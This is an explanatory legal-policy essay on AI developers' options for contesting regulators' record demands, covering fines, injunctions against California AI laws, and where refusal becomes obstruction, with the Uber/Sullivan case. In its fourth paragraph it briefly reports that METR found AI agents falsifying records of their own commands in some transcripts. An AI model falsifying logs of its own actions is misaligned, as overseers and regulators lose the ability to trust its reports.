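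Daily fines shift the risk of delay to the company. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer that refused for six months while it litigated, then lost, could owe about $180 million on one count. *Ex parte Young* (1908) forbids penalties so heavy that they scare people out of going to court, and a developer's lawyers would cite it. Congress could avoid the dispute by pausing the fines for a company that sues within, for example, ten days and deposits the disputed records with the court. Congress should also expect that the government will have to sue to collect fines. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, and a developer would claim the same right.

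A company can also sue before anyone demands anything, and ask a judge to suspend the law while the case proceeds. The two Californian disputes had opposite results at this stage. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI applied for an injunction on 16 January 2026, argued its case on 23 February and lost nine days later, so AB 2013 has applied to xAI throughout the litigation. The business groups that challenged the climate risk law persuaded the Ninth Circuit to suspend it in November 2025, and companies still don't have to comply. That preliminary ruling won them a year's delay before any trial, which would usually be too long for an inspector who wants last month's logs.

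### Where refusal becomes obstruction

A company that lawfully refuses a request tells the official what it is withholding and why, and preserves the information until someone decides whether it must be handed over. Destroying, altering or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started, is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Lying to federal officials about a material fact, or obstructing a proceeding before an agency or Congress, carries up to five years.

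Deleting records is the easiest way for an AI developer to commit obstruction. A company may delete old logs under an ordinary retention policy, but it has to stop once it expects an investigation. If it lets an automatic system keep deleting them, it could lose the lawsuit even if prosecutors can't prove intent. The fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI their preservation letter in August partly so that it couldn't later claim it didn't know. A company would also mislead the regulator if it certified logs as complete while knowing they had gaps. METR found that agents had falsified the records of their own commands in some of the Hugging Face transcripts, for example. OpenAI hadn't obstructed anyone in that case, but a company that knew about such gaps would have to disclose them rather than certify the logs as complete.

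Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is the closest example so far of an executive who went beyond lawful refusal. In November 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber, hackers told him that they had stolen the data of millions more users. Ten days earlier, he had given the commission sworn testimony about the company's security. He had the hackers paid $100,000, had them sign an agreement falsely stating that they had taken no data, and kept the breach from the FTC. In 2022 a jury convicted him of concealing a crime and of obstructing the commission, which did not require the FTC to have entered Uber's offices. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2025.
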